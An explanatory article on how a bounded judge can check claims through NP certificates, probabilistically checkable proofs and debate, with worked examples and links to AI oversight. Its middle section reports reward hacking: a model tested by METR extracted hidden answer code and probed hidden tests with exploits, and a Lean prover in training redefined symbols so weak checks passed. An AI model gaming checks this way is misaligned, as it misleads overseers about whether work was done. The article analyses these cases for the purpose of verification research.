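# NP certificates, probabilistically checkable proofs and debate as ways for a bounded judge to check a claim

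## Claims, provers and judges with limited resources

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by the resources, chiefly time and memory, that a computer needs to solve them. One branch studies how to check answers instead of how to find them. It considers a judge who must decide whether an answer is right, but who cannot redo the work behind it and has no particular reason to trust whoever did that work. Researchers ask what evidence would let the judge decide, and how little of that evidence the judge needs to look at.

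In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Business Today's *OpenAI says it cracked 90 year old, Navier Stokes maths problem*, around 10,000 agents worked for about 88 hours, exchanged about 2.7 million messages and generated roughly 130 billion tokens (fragments of words). Nobody can retrace that much work. Mathematicians received a 166-page manuscript, which they describe in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) as probably correct and very hard to learn anything from. Checking the manuscript takes far less work than repeating the search, but it is still hard.

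Complexity theory reduces such situations to a few parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. The prover is a powerful, untrusted party who supplies evidence for the claim, and the judge is the party with limited resources who decides whether to accept it. (Complexity theorists usually call the judge the verifier.) A method of checking then needs two guarantees:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, some evidence exists that makes the judge accept.
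- Soundness: if the claim is false, the judge rejects, always or with a stated probability, whatever a dishonest prover writes.

Neither completeness nor soundness is useful alone, since a judge can get perfect completeness by accepting everything and perfect soundness by rejecting everything. Together they give a strong guarantee because soundness covers every possible string, not only the ones a prover is likely to think of.

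When the judge tosses coins, soundness is a bound on the probability of accepting a false claim. Mathieson (2012), in *A Proof Checking View of Parameterized Complexity*, uses the customary figures: the judge accepts a true claim with probability 1, given the right proof, and a false claim with probability at most 1/2. As he notes, these figures are somewhat arbitrary. A judge who repeats the check ten times with fresh coins, and rejects if any round fails, accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/1024. Gezer (2026), in *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error*, distinguishes "weak" error, which counts only false acceptances, from "strong" error, which also counts cases where the judge runs forever on a false claim.

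Many theorems in this area give the prover unlimited computing power. This strengthens soundness, because the guarantee then holds however much computing power a cheating prover has. But it weakens completeness, because a real prover might never find the convincing evidence, even though it exists.

### Claims as strings, and polynomial time

A machine handles only strings of symbols, so a question must be written as strings before a machine can judge it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes the standard conversion. It starts with a yes-or-no question about a class of objects, such as "is this number prime?", and an encoding that writes each object as a string of 0s and 1s. A string refers to an object only under a chosen encoding, as 101 refers to five in binary. The problem is then the set of strings for which the answer is yes, which for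 primes in binary begins 10, 11, 101, 111. A single claim has the form "this string belongs to that set", so "five is prime" becomes "101 belongs to the set of binary primes".

The size of the input is the length of the string, n. A 60-digit binary numeral can denote a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds, which is why theorists measure running time against n and not against the number. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, on every input of length n, it stops within a constant multiple of some fixed power of n steps, such as n² or n³. Exponential time means growth like 2ⁿ. At n = 100, n² is ten thousand and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

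Two old algorithms show the difference. Euclid's algorithm decides whether two numbers have a common factor by repeatedly taking remainders. It needs at most five remainders per decimal digit, or 2,000 for a pair of 400-digit numbers. Trial division looks for a factor of one number by testing candidates in turn. On a 400-digit number it may need something like 10²⁰⁰ divisions, even if it stops at the square root. Polynomial time counts as feasible by convention. The convention is rough, since it also covers algorithms that take n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, which are useless in practice. It appeals mostly because it does not depend on the make of the computer.

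### P, NP, coNP and PSPACE

Theorists sort problems into classes according to what it takes to decide them. Four classes matter most for checking.

P is the class of problems that a machine can decide in polynomial time, such as whether two whole numbers have a common factor greater than 1. A polynomial-time judge can decide these problems without a prover.

NP is the class of problems in which every true claim has a certificate and no false claim does. A certificate is a short string that the judge reads in full and checks in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether the variables of a propositional formula can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. Any setting that makes the formula true is a certificate.

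coNP contains the same problems with yes and no exchanged. "This formula has no satisfying assignment" is a coNP claim. A single assignment is enough to refute it, but nobody knows of a short string that would establish it in every case.

PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input length n, with no limit on time. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives as an example perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go, where the problem is to decide whether the first player has a winning strategy from a given position. The tree of possible games is exponentially large, but a machine can explore it one line at a time and reuse the same memory for each line.

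P lies inside both NP and coNP, because a judge who can work out the answer alone can ignore any certificate. NP and coNP lie inside PSPACE, because a machine with enough memory to check one certificate can try them all in turn, reusing the same memory each time.

Most complexity theorists believe that the four classes are all different, but nobody has proved that any two of them are. If NP and coNP differ, then P and NP differ, and if P and NP differ, then P and PSPACE differ. Nobody has proved the converse of either implication. Theorists have proved that P differs from EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. PSPACE contains P and is contained in EXP, so it must differ from at least one of them.

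P versus NP was still open in late November 2026, when Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, wrote about what would be at risk if AI solved it. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* ("Breakthrough after 47 years of searching") reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had by then independently produced proofs that VP differs from VNP. Leslie Valiant posed this algebraic analogue of P versus NP, which concerns computing polynomials, in 1979, and proving it would still leave P versus NP open. Both companies published versions in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof, but both proofs still awaited review by independent experts, and Anthropic acknowledged that no human mathematician had checked its proof.

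A theorem that extends what a judge can check from NP to PSPACE is a gain only if the two classes differ, which has not been proved. If P equaled PSPACE, a polynomial-time judge could decide every problem in these four classes unaided, and a prover could at most save the judge some other resource.

### What a judge can run short of

Time is only one of the things a judge may lack. Theorems about checking limit the judge in at least these ways:

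- Running time, the number of elementary steps. Irving and colleagues let the judge be any polynomial-time algorithm, as a stand-in for a human.
- Bits read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits that the judge inspects and put no limit on how much the provers write.
- Random coins. Mathieson budgets these separately from the bits of proof that the judge reads.
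- Rounds of exchange, the number of times the parties speak in turn.
- Memory. Gezer's judge has a fixed, finite amount of it, however long the input.
- Questions to a human expert, which may cost more than everything else on the list.

To reason about that last item, theorists use an oracle, a black-box function that anyone with access can question but not inspect. The oracle answers each question in a single step. It can stand for an external database, or for human judgement on matters that no one can write down as a program. Theorists use the word "query" both for one bit that the judge reads and for one question to an oracle. These take very different amounts of effort when the oracle is a person, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how questions about human values would change their own count.

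Results that count different resources are not directly comparable, as two theorems about debate show. Irving and colleagues show that a judge with polynomial running time, who hears two optimal players exchange polynomially many statements, can decide every problem in PSPACE. *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* (2012) shows that debate reaches exactly P when the judge has constant memory and a constant number of coins, and both sides see everything the other says. The theorems are compatible because they concern different judges. The rules of the debate also matter. The 2012 paper shows that a judge with the same limits on memory and coins reaches PSPACE when the prover cannot see the opponent's messages.

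The value of a resource also depends on what else the judge has. Suppose a polynomial-time judge receives no proof but may toss a number of coins proportional to log n. The coins can fall in only polynomially many ways, so the judge could go through every outcome and compute the exact probability of accepting without tossing any. The coins therefore don't let the judge decide anything new. They become useful when the judge also has a proof and can use them to choose which parts to read.

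### A formula with two satisfying assignments

One small formula is enough to show how the kinds of checking differ:

φ = (x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)

The variables x, y and z are each 1 (true) or 0 (false), and "or" allows both sides to be true. Each bracket is a clause, and φ is true when all three clauses are true. The eight possible assignments are written in the order x, y, z.

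| x, y, z | x or y | not x or z | not y or not z | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The only assignments that satisfy φ are (1,0,1) and (0,1,0). This also follows directly from the clauses. If x is 1, the middle clause forces z to be 1, and then the last clause forces y to be 0. If x is 0, the first clause forces y to be 1, and then the last clause forces z to be 0.

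Consider three claims about φ:

- φ is satisfiable.
- φ has exactly two satisfying assignments.
- For every x there are y and z that satisfy φ.

All three claims are true, and with only eight rows the judge can check them without a prover. A formula with 300 variables has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows, and at that size some claims are much harder to check than others. One satisfying row is enough to prove satisfiability, such as (1,0,1) for φ. For the counting claim, the two satisfying rows prove that there are at least two, but they don't rule out a third elsewhere in the table. A machine with polynomial memory could go through the rows and keep a running total, so the problem is in PSPACE, but the judge does not have the time to do this.

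The "for every" claim needs a reply to each value of x. The reply is y = 1 and z = 0 when x is 0, and y = 0 and z = 1 when x is 1. Changing the word order to "there are y and z that satisfy φ for every x" makes the claim false, because no single pair works for both values of x. In a formula with 150 variables in place of x, a full list of replies would have 2¹⁵⁰ entries.

A prover who wants to support any of these claims can only send the judge more symbols. The string 101 is the number five under one encoding and a satisfying assignment of φ under another, and a dishonest prover can write 111 just as easily. Brown-Cohen and colleagues remark that theorists routinely attribute "meaning" to such strings, although a prover may write anything, so the judge's check has to enforce any structure the strings have. There are three main ways to do this. The judge can read a short certificate in full,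 sample a few bits of a proof written in a special format, or listen to two provers who contradict each other and settle one small point in their dispute. For each method, we can ask what makes a string count as evidence for a claim and what the judge has to assume for it to count.

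## NP certificates, which the judge reads in full

A certificate is useless without a rule for checking it. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, defines NP through such a rule, written here as R(w, s). The string w encodes the claim, and s is whatever the prover has sent. A problem L is in NP if there are a polynomial-time rule R and a fixed power k such that, for every string w:

w is in L if and only if there is a string s, with |s| ≤ |w|ᵏ, for which R(w, s) holds.

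The bars stand for length, and a string s that passes is a certificate for w. The left-to-right direction of the "if and only if" is completeness, and the right-to-left direction is soundness.

The definition needs the limit on the length of s. The judge's time depends on the length of w and s together, so a prover who sent an exponentially long string would also give the judge exponential time to read it. Without the limit, the definition would even admit problems that no algorithm can solve, such as the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. A complete record of a run that stops would be a valid certificate, and a machine could check it step by step, but nobody can compute in advance how long such a record might have to be.

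For satisfiability, R(w, s) holds when w encodes a formula and s encodes an assignment that makes the formula true. Suppose the formula is φ = (x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z), and the prover sends 101. The judge checks that the string has three symbols, each 0 or 1, and assigns them in order to x, y and z. Then x = 1 makes the first clause true, z = 1 the second, and y = 0 the third. The judge accepts after reading the whole string, without checking the other seven assignments.

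### What makes 101 an assignment

The judge treats the string 101 as an assignment only because R pairs its symbols with x, y and z. Cook also gives a rule for composite numbers, under which s passes if it denotes a factor of the number in the claim, other than 1 or that number itself. Under this rule, with numbers written in binary, 101 denotes five, so it passes as a certificate that 35 is composite but fails as a certificate that 21 is.

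The judge could use a different rule to read 101. If 0 stood for true and 1 for false, 101 would be the assignment (0,1,0), which also satisfies φ, so the judge would still accept the string, but for a different reason. If L is in P, the rule can be to work out whether w is in L and ignore s. Every string then passes when the claim is true, so 101 provides no evidence for it.

A string counts as evidence for a claim only under a checking rule, and only because that rule has a mathematical property: no string passes when the claim is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' remark that only the judge's check enforces structure applies to NP, probabilistically checkable proofs and debate. Their formal definition of debate therefore specifies a procedure for the judge and a condition for winning, but not what the messages are supposed to mean.

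The judge no longer has to trust the prover, but does have to trust that w encodes the intended claim, that R is sound for claims of that kind, and that the machine carries out R correctly.

### Why the prover's motives do not matter

To see soundness at work on a false claim, add two clauses to φ, one for each of its satisfying assignments:

ψ = φ and (not x or y or not z) and (x or not y or z)

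The first new clause is false only at (1,0,1), and the second only at (0,1,0). No assignment satisfies ψ, so all eight strings fail, whether the prover is a liar, an honest person who has made a mistake or a machine that prints random bits. The value of testimony, by contrast, depends on whether the witness is honest and competent.

It doesn't matter how hard the prover searched, either. Under a sound rule, no string passes for a false claim, so a string that passes proves the claim even if it was the only one to pass out of a trillion the prover tried.

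The judge learns much less from rejecting a string than from accepting one. The string 111 fails for φ even though φ is satisfiable, so a failure shows only that the string tested is not a certificate. The prover's abilities and motives matter here, because a prover may be unable to find a certificate or may choose to withhold one.

A prover only needs to be able to decide whether formulas are satisfiable because, as Cook points out, anyone who can do that can also produce satisfying assignments. For φ, the prover first asks whether the formula stays satisfiable with x = 1, and it does. It is no longer satisfiable if y = 1 as well, so y must be 0, and then z = 1 works. These three yes-or-no answers give the assignment 101. A formula with 300 variables needs 300 answers.

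In 1971 Cook proved that satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that a machine can translate every problem in NP into it in polynomial time. Given any rule R and any claim w, the machine writes a formula that describes the judge's computation when it applies R to w and an unknown string s. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some s would make the judge accept. A claim about factors or about colouring a map can therefore be turned into a claim that a formula is satisfiable.

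### Factors, primes and a missing third assignment

A factor is a simple certificate that a number is composite. For a 400-digit number, the prover names a factor and the judge checks it with one division. The judge could decide whether the number is composite without the prover, using a polynomial-time algorithm. But the certificate also gives the judge a factor. The algorithm does not produce one, and Cook thinks it unlikely that any polynomial-time algorithm can.

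"This number is prime" looks much harder to certify, because it says that something does not exist. Yet in 1975 Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime has a short certificate. He relied on a theorem of Édouard Lucas. A number n is prime if there is a number a such that

- aⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by n, and
- for every prime factor q of n − 1, the power a⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ᐟ𐞥 leaves a remainder other than 1.

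To certify that 7 is prime, the prover sends a = 3 and the prime factors of 6, which are 2 and 3. The judge computes 3⁶ = 729, 3³ = 27 and 3² = 9, which leave remainders of 1, 6 and 2 when divided by 7. These pass the test, which requires the first remainder to be 1 and the other two to be different from 1.

Suppose a prover claims that 85 is prime and sends a = 4, with 6 and 14 as the "prime factors" of 84. The number 4⁸⁴ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 85, and both 4¹⁴ and 4⁶ leave 16. These results pass the judge's tests even though 85 is 5 × 17, because 6 and 14 are not prime and the judge never checked. The rule must therefore require the judge to check that the listed factors are prime. With the real prime factors of 84, which are 2, 3 and 7, the attempt fails because 4²⁸ leaves remainder 1.

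A Pratt certificate that n is prime lists the prime factors of n − 1. To show that those factors are prime, it includes a certificate for each of them, then for the prime factors listed in those certificates, and so on down to 2. The total length is still short, roughly the square of the number of digits in n. Finding the certificate can be difficult because the prover has to factor n − 1.

Some other negative claims have short certificates. Cook's example is "b has no divisor between 1 and a", and its certificate is the complete prime factorisation of b. For example, 1001 = 7 × 11 × 13, so it has no divisor between 1 and 7.

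Claiming that φ has no third satisfying assignment is the same as claiming that ψ is unsatisfiable. This small formula has a short proof because each value of x forces the values of y and z. In a larger formula, the clauses may force very little, and the number of cases can double with each variable they leave open. The full truth table would decide the claim, but it is not a short string.

Some large formulas are easy to refute. If "x" and "not x" both appear as clauses, the judge needs to see only those two. But for unsatisfiability to be in NP, one rule must provide a short certificate for every unsatisfiable formula, and nobody knows of such a rule. Cook states the problem in terms of tautologies, which are formulas true under every assignment. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when its negation is a tautology, and NP differs from coNP exactly when no formal proof system has short proofs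 of all tautologies. Most theorists expect that NP and coNP differ. The history of primes is a reason for some caution, because the obvious way to show that a number is prime was also to rule out every possible divisor, until number theory supplied a better way.

### One trained agent and a fallible judge

Irving and colleagues use these classes to compare ways of training an AI system. Their polynomial-time stand-in for the human judge, H, looks at a question q and outputs yes or no. If H answers questions directly, the system learns to imitate those answers. This is supervised learning, and the formula H(q) corresponds to P. If H instead judges answers that an agent has found, the formula is

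∃x. H(q, x)

which reads "there is an x such that H accepts x as an answer to q". It corresponds to NP, and to reinforcement learning with a single agent, in which training makes whatever earns H's approval more likely. (Formulas that alternate "there is" with "for all" correspond to debates between two agents.) Their example of a task at this level is a robot's backflip, which a person can recognise but could not perform through the robot's controls.

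The comparison has a limit even with a perfect judge. If someone asks where to go on holiday and the agent answers "Alaska", the answer implies that no better destination exists, but it contains no certificate for that negative claim.

With an imperfect judge there is a more serious objection, which goes as follows:

1. In the definition of NP, R accepts a string only if the claim is true. A rule that ever accepts a string for a false claim is not a checking rule for that problem.
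2. A human judge, or a program that stands in for one, accepts some wrong answers.
3. The formula ∃x. H(q, x) covers every string. It is true if H accepts a correct answer, and equally true if some string merely fools H.
4. Training rewards the agent for H's approval and has no separate access to the truth.
5. A trained agent that wins H's approval has therefore shown that some string convinces H, and this is weaker than showing that its answer is right.

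The second premise is hard to deny. Irving and colleagues discuss belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believed. The third premise is purely logical, but it changes what an error rate means. Suppose H wrongly accepts one in a million wrong answers. That would be an excellent record on answers drawn at random, but an agent that searches ten million wrong answers will find about ten that pass. Repeating the check helps H less than it helps a judge who tosses fresh coins each time, because H may make the same mistake about the same string every time. A majority vote among several people, one of the remedies Irving and colleagues suggest, removes only the mistakes that most of the voters do not share.

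A defender of the analogy can object to the fourth premise by arguing that training won't necessarily find a fooling string just because one exists. Where a correct answer is easier to find than a convincing wrong one, reinforcement learning may well settle on the correct answer, and this is probably what happens for many tasks. But the reply is weakest for the questions that matter most here, where the right answer is beyond the agent and the judge cannot tell, because the only strings left to find are ones that fool H.

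METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, documented ways a model can satisfy a checker without doing the task as intended. It ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and looked for cheating, which it defines as scoring better through a bug in the test environment or a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

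METR reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gives 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It also notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The evaluation shows what the model did under test but not how it came to behave that way.

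### What a formal proof checker can cure

A proof in a formal language such as Lean is much closer to an NP certificate. The claim is a formal statement, the proof serves as the certificate, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel is correct, it rejects any invalid step, however eloquent the argument or believable its conclusion.

Even so, a model in training can find gaps in the checks around the kernel. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a model that learned to write Lean proofs by reinforcement learning. Around the 80th training step, the share of proofs that passed jumped. The team's checks confirmed that each file compiled and that the target theorem still appeared in it as given, but the model could edit everything else in the file. A definition placed earlier in a Lean file can change what a symbol in the theorem refers to,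 so that the same text states something easier to prove.

The team wrote a stricter check that analyses the structure of the whole file and looks for such tricks. It then resumed training from step 80 with the new check as the reward, and compared the two models on 1,024 problems:

| Proofs that passed, out of 1,024 | Trained on the old checks (step 100) | Trained on the stricter check (step 96) |
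|---|---|---|
| Old checks | 999 | 702 |
| Old checks and stricter check | 286 | 499 |

The first model scored almost perfectly on the old checks, but about seven in ten of its accepted proofs failed the stricter check. Training with the repaired reward led to a lower score on the old checks, but many more proofs passed the stricter one. This illustrates the fourth premise in a setting where the kernel itself may have made no mistake. The stricter check is also a program and could have gaps of its own.

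Lean's developers offer a tool called Comparator for this kind of problem. According to its page on Lean Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, a proof that passes is guaranteed to prove the same statement as a separate challenge file, use only permitted axioms and be accepted by the kernel. The guarantee holds only if, among other conditions, the kernel is correct and the proof cannot break out of its sandbox. The user can add a second kernel, so that only one of the two has to be correct. Lean's language reference recommends this level of checking for high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI".

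Such precautions respond to real failures. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let one command report success even though the proof had not passed the kernel in the ordinary way. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it.

However, no version of the kernel can check whether the formal statement is the one people had in mind. Lean's natural numbers, for example, have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a statement copied faithfully from a textbook can change its meaning without warning. A statement may also omit a condition or make contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. Aristotle, a system built by the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of problem 124 on the list of problems posed by the mathematician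 Paul Erdős, but nobody noticed that this version was weaker than Erdős intended until the system found a trivial proof.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks over 13 versions of five collections of Lean problems, about 10,000 problems in all, with many duplicates between versions. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases a machine could prove that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample to the stated theorem. Such errors can also make a model look worse than it is. Two models solved none of 20 statements with proven faults, but after the statements were corrected, one model solved three and the other solved two.

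Finding a mismatch of meaning is harder to automate. The same researchers asked language models to compare informal problems with their formal versions, using 92 problems whose errors were already labelled. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so a person still had to check them.

A formal checker therefore lets the judge skip the proof, which may run to thousands of lines, but the judge must still read the statement and its definitions carefully. For the recent Lean proofs that VP differs from VNP, this would mean checking how the files define VP and VNP. A formal checker also works only for claims that someone can state formally. Irving and colleagues give the example of a question that people might ask an AI system, "Should we interview Eve?", along with her résumé and links to her past work. That question has no formal statement for a kernel to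 check, so the judge is again a person who can be fooled.

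## Probabilistically checkable proofs, which the judge samples

An NP certificate is short compared with a full search, but it can be longer than a judge wants to read. Checking only a random part of an ordinary certificate saves effort but works badly.

Suppose a formula has 1,000 clauses with three variables each, and the prover's assignment violates exactly one clause. Sudan (1998) points out in *Probabilistic Verification of Proofs* that a wrong assignment always contains an error only three bits long, namely the values of the variables in a violated clause. The difficulty is finding those three bits. One random check hits the violated clause with probability 1/1,000, so the judge needs 693 checks, or 2,079 bits read, for a 50% chance of finding it (1 − 0.999⁶⁹³ ≈ 0.5). If the formula has 300 variables, the judge would do better to read the whole assignment, which is 300 bits long.

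A dishonest prover can often make the error rare. For example, the formula ψ, which adds two clauses to φ, is unsatisfiable, yet the assignment (1,0,1) satisfies four of its five clauses. Sampling is useful only if a false claim forces errors into a large share of the proof, whatever the prover writes. A probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, uses a format with this property.

### Coins, queries and the PCP theorem

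The judge of a PCP reads the claim in full, tosses coins to choose positions in the proof, and reads only the bits at those positions. Each bit read is a query. Arora and Safra (1998), in *Probabilistic Checking of Proofs*, classify problems by the number of coins and queries the judge needs. A problem is in PCP[r, q] if it has a polynomial-time judge who, on claims of length n, tosses at most r(n) coins and makes at most q(n) queries, and who meets the usual completeness and soundness conditions. Completeness means that a true claim must have a proof that always passes, and soundness means that any proof of a false claim must fail with probability at least 1/2.

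A judge that tosses no coins and makes polynomially many queries can check exactly the problems in NP. If it also tosses polynomially many coins, it can check proofs of exponential length. Goldwasser explains in *On the Work of Madhu Sudan* that such proofs cover every problem in NEXPTIME, the counterpart of NP in which the certificate and the time to check it may both be exponentially long.

The number of coins the judge flips limits how long a useful proof can be. Twenty coins can fall in about a million ways. If each outcome sends the judge to three places, all the outcomes together cover at most about three million places, and the prover can leave out the rest. In general, a judge who flips r coins and chooses q places before reading any of them needs a proof of at most q·2ʳ places. That length is polynomial in n when q is constant and r is a constant multiple of log n.

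The PCP theorem states that

NP = PCP[O(log n), O(1)].

Here O(log n) means at most a constant multiple of log n, and O(1) means a constant. Every true claim in an NP problem therefore has a proof of polynomial length that a judge can check by reading a fixed number of bits, however long the claim is. Arora and Safra proved a version with O(log n) queries and then reduced the number to roughly the square root of log n. *Proof verification and the hardness of approximation problems* (1998), by Sanjeev Arora, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy, reduced this to a constant. Both papers first appeared at the same conference in 1992. Arora and Safra also show that it is hard to reduce the number of coins, because P would equal NP if coins and queries could both grow more slowly than log n.

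One half of the equation is easy to prove. If the judge tosses only O(log n) coins, a judge with more time can read the entire proof, try every possible outcome of the tosses and confirm that each leads to acceptance, so the PCP serves as an ordinary NP certificate. The other half is hard because it requires a way to rewrite every NP certificate as a PCP. The known method runs in polynomial time, so a prover who already has a satisfying assignment can produce the PCP without further search.

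### A gap in the share of satisfiable clauses

The theorem has an equivalent form that does not mention proofs or judges. It states that there are a constant δ > 0 and a polynomial-time translation from formulas to formulas, with at most three variables per clause, such that

- a satisfiable formula becomes another satisfiable formula, and
- an unsatisfiable formula becomes one in which every assignment violates at least a share δ of the clauses.

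No translated formula falls in the gap between these two cases.

Such a translation makes a PCP easy to build. The prover sends a satisfying assignment for the translated formula, and the judge checks random clauses. If the claim is false, each check fails with probability at least δ, so a fixed number of checks brings the error below 1/2.

The translation in the other direction starts with a judge who reads three bits, and it treats every bit of the proof as a variable. For each outcome of the coin flips, the judge would reject at most eight combinations of the three bits, and each rejected combination can be excluded by one clause. The formula consists of all these clauses, and its length is polynomial because the coin flips have only polynomially many outcomes. If the original claim is false, then for every proof at least half of the outcomes lead to rejection, and for each of those outcomes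 the proof violates at least one of at most eight clauses. Every assignment therefore violates at least 1/16 of the clauses. If the judge reads a larger fixed number of bits, each outcome needs more clauses, so the gap is smaller but still constant.

If each clause has three different variables, δ cannot be larger than 1/8. A random assignment violates each clause with probability 1/8, so some assignment violates at most an eighth of them. Johan Håstad showed in *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* (2001) that δ can be arbitrarily close to 1/8. The judge then needs six checks, or 18 bits, compared with 693 checks for the untranslated formula with 1,000 clauses.

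The gap also matters outside proof checking, because it implies that finding an assignment that satisfies even 88% of the clauses is NP-hard for formulas of this kind, including those that can be fully satisfied. Goldwasser describes how similar results followed for many optimisation problems. For about twenty years, nobody had been able to explain why certain problems were so hard to approximate well.

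### The Hadamard code

Error-correcting codes make such proofs possible. A code turns a message into a longer string, called a codeword, so that any two codewords differ in many places. The Hadamard code does this by listing the parity of every subset of the message's bits. The parity is 0 if the subset contains an even number of 1s, and 1 otherwise.

The message is the satisfying assignment (1,0,1) of φ. A three-bit string r marks which of x, y and z to add, and T(r) is the sum of the marked values. This sum and those below are modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0.

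| r | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | z | y | y + z | x | x + z | x + y | x + y + z |
| T(r) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The codeword is 01011010. The other satisfying assignment, (0,1,0), has the codeword 00110011, which differs from the first in four of the eight places. Any two Hadamard codewords differ in exactly half of their places, even if the messages differ in only one bit.

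A dishonest prover may of course send a table that is not a codeword. To catch this, the judge can use a test that Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised for checking programs. In a codeword, the parities add up:

T(r) + T(s) = T(r + s)

where r + s adds the two strings place by place. For example, 011 + 110 = 101, and the table gives 1 + 1 = 0. The judge picks r and s at random, reads three bits and rejects if the equation fails.

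This linearity test comes with a guarantee. If T differs from every codeword in at least a share d of its places, the test rejects with probability at least d. The proof is short and uses tools that Trevisan (2004) sets out in *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity*:

1. Let F(r) be 1 where T(r) = 0, and −1 where T(r) = 1. The test passes exactly when F(r)F(s)F(r + s) = 1.
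2. For each message a, let cₐ be the share of places where T agrees with the codeword of a, minus the share where it disagrees. The squares of these numbers add up to 1.
3. The average of F(r)F(s)F(r + s) over all r and s is the sum of the cubes of the cₐ. Because the squares add up to 1, this sum is at most the largest cₐ.
4. The test therefore passes with probability at most (1 + the largest cₐ)/2, which is the share of places where T agrees with its nearest codeword.

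Suppose the prover changes the last bit of the codeword and sends 01011011. One place in eight is wrong, so the test is guaranteed to reject with probability at least 12.5%. It actually rejects for 18 of the 64 choices of r and s, or about 28%. The string 11111111 fails for every choice, because 1 + 1 is 0 modulo 2, not 1.

Even when a table is close to a codeword, the judge cannot trust any particular place in it, since the prover may have damaged that one. To find the parity for r, the judge instead picks a random s, reads T(s) and T(s + r), and adds the two bits. In a codeword, the contribution of s cancels, leaving the parity for r. Each place is uniformly random on its own, so if a share d of the table is wrong, the answer is right with probability at least 1 − 2d. In the damaged table 01011011, reading place 111 directly always gives the wrong answer, but the two reads give the right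 answer for six of the eight choices of s.

### Testing equations by random sums

The judge also has to find out whether the encoded assignment satisfies φ. Each clause becomes an equation:

- "x or y" becomes (1 + x)(1 + y) = 0.
- "not x or z" becomes x(1 + z) = 0.
- "not y or not z" becomes yz = 0.

The left-hand side is 1 exactly when the clause is false. A clause with three variables gives a product of three factors, but an extra variable can stand for the product of two of them, so no equation needs a product of more than two variables.

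Testing the equations one at a time would have the same weakness as sampling clauses, so the judge instead tosses a coin for each equation and adds up the equations whose coins land heads. If all the equations hold, so does the sum. If at least one fails, the sum fails with probability exactly 1/2, because whatever the other coins show, the coin for a failing equation determines whether the sum holds. For instance, the assignment (1,1,1) violates only the third equation, so the sum fails exactly when the third coin lands heads. One failure among 1,000 equations is therefore as easy to detect as 500 failures.

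The sum can involve too many products for the judge to work it out from individual bits. The prover therefore supplies another table, U, the Hadamard codeword for all the products of two message bits. An assignment to three variables has nine such products (xx, xy, xz, yx and so on), so U has 2⁹ = 512 places. A single variable is also a product, since xx = x when x is 0 or 1. Every sum of equations is then a parity of products, possibly with 1 added, and the judge can recover it from U with two reads.

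The judge must also check that T and U come from the same assignment. In honest tables, the product of two parities from T is a parity from U, as in (x + z)y = xy + zy. The judge picks two random parities from T, multiplies them and compares the result with the matching entry in U. If U encodes anything other than the products of the bits encoded in T, this test would find a mismatch between the undamaged codewords with probability at least 1/4.

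One round of all these tests takes 12 reads: three for each linearity test, four for the comparison and two for the equations. If the formula is unsatisfiable, a round fails with probability at least 1/20, whatever the prover has written:

- If either table differs from every codeword in more than 1/20 of its places, its linearity test fails at least that often.
- If both tables are close to codewords but the codewords do not match, the comparison fails with probability at least 1/4 − 4/20 = 1/20. The subtracted 4/20 allows for damaged places among the four that the judge reads.
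- If the codewords match, the assignment they encode violates some equation, and the random sum fails with probability at least 1/2 − 2/20.

Fourteen rounds, or 168 reads, bring the error below 1/2 for a formula of any size.

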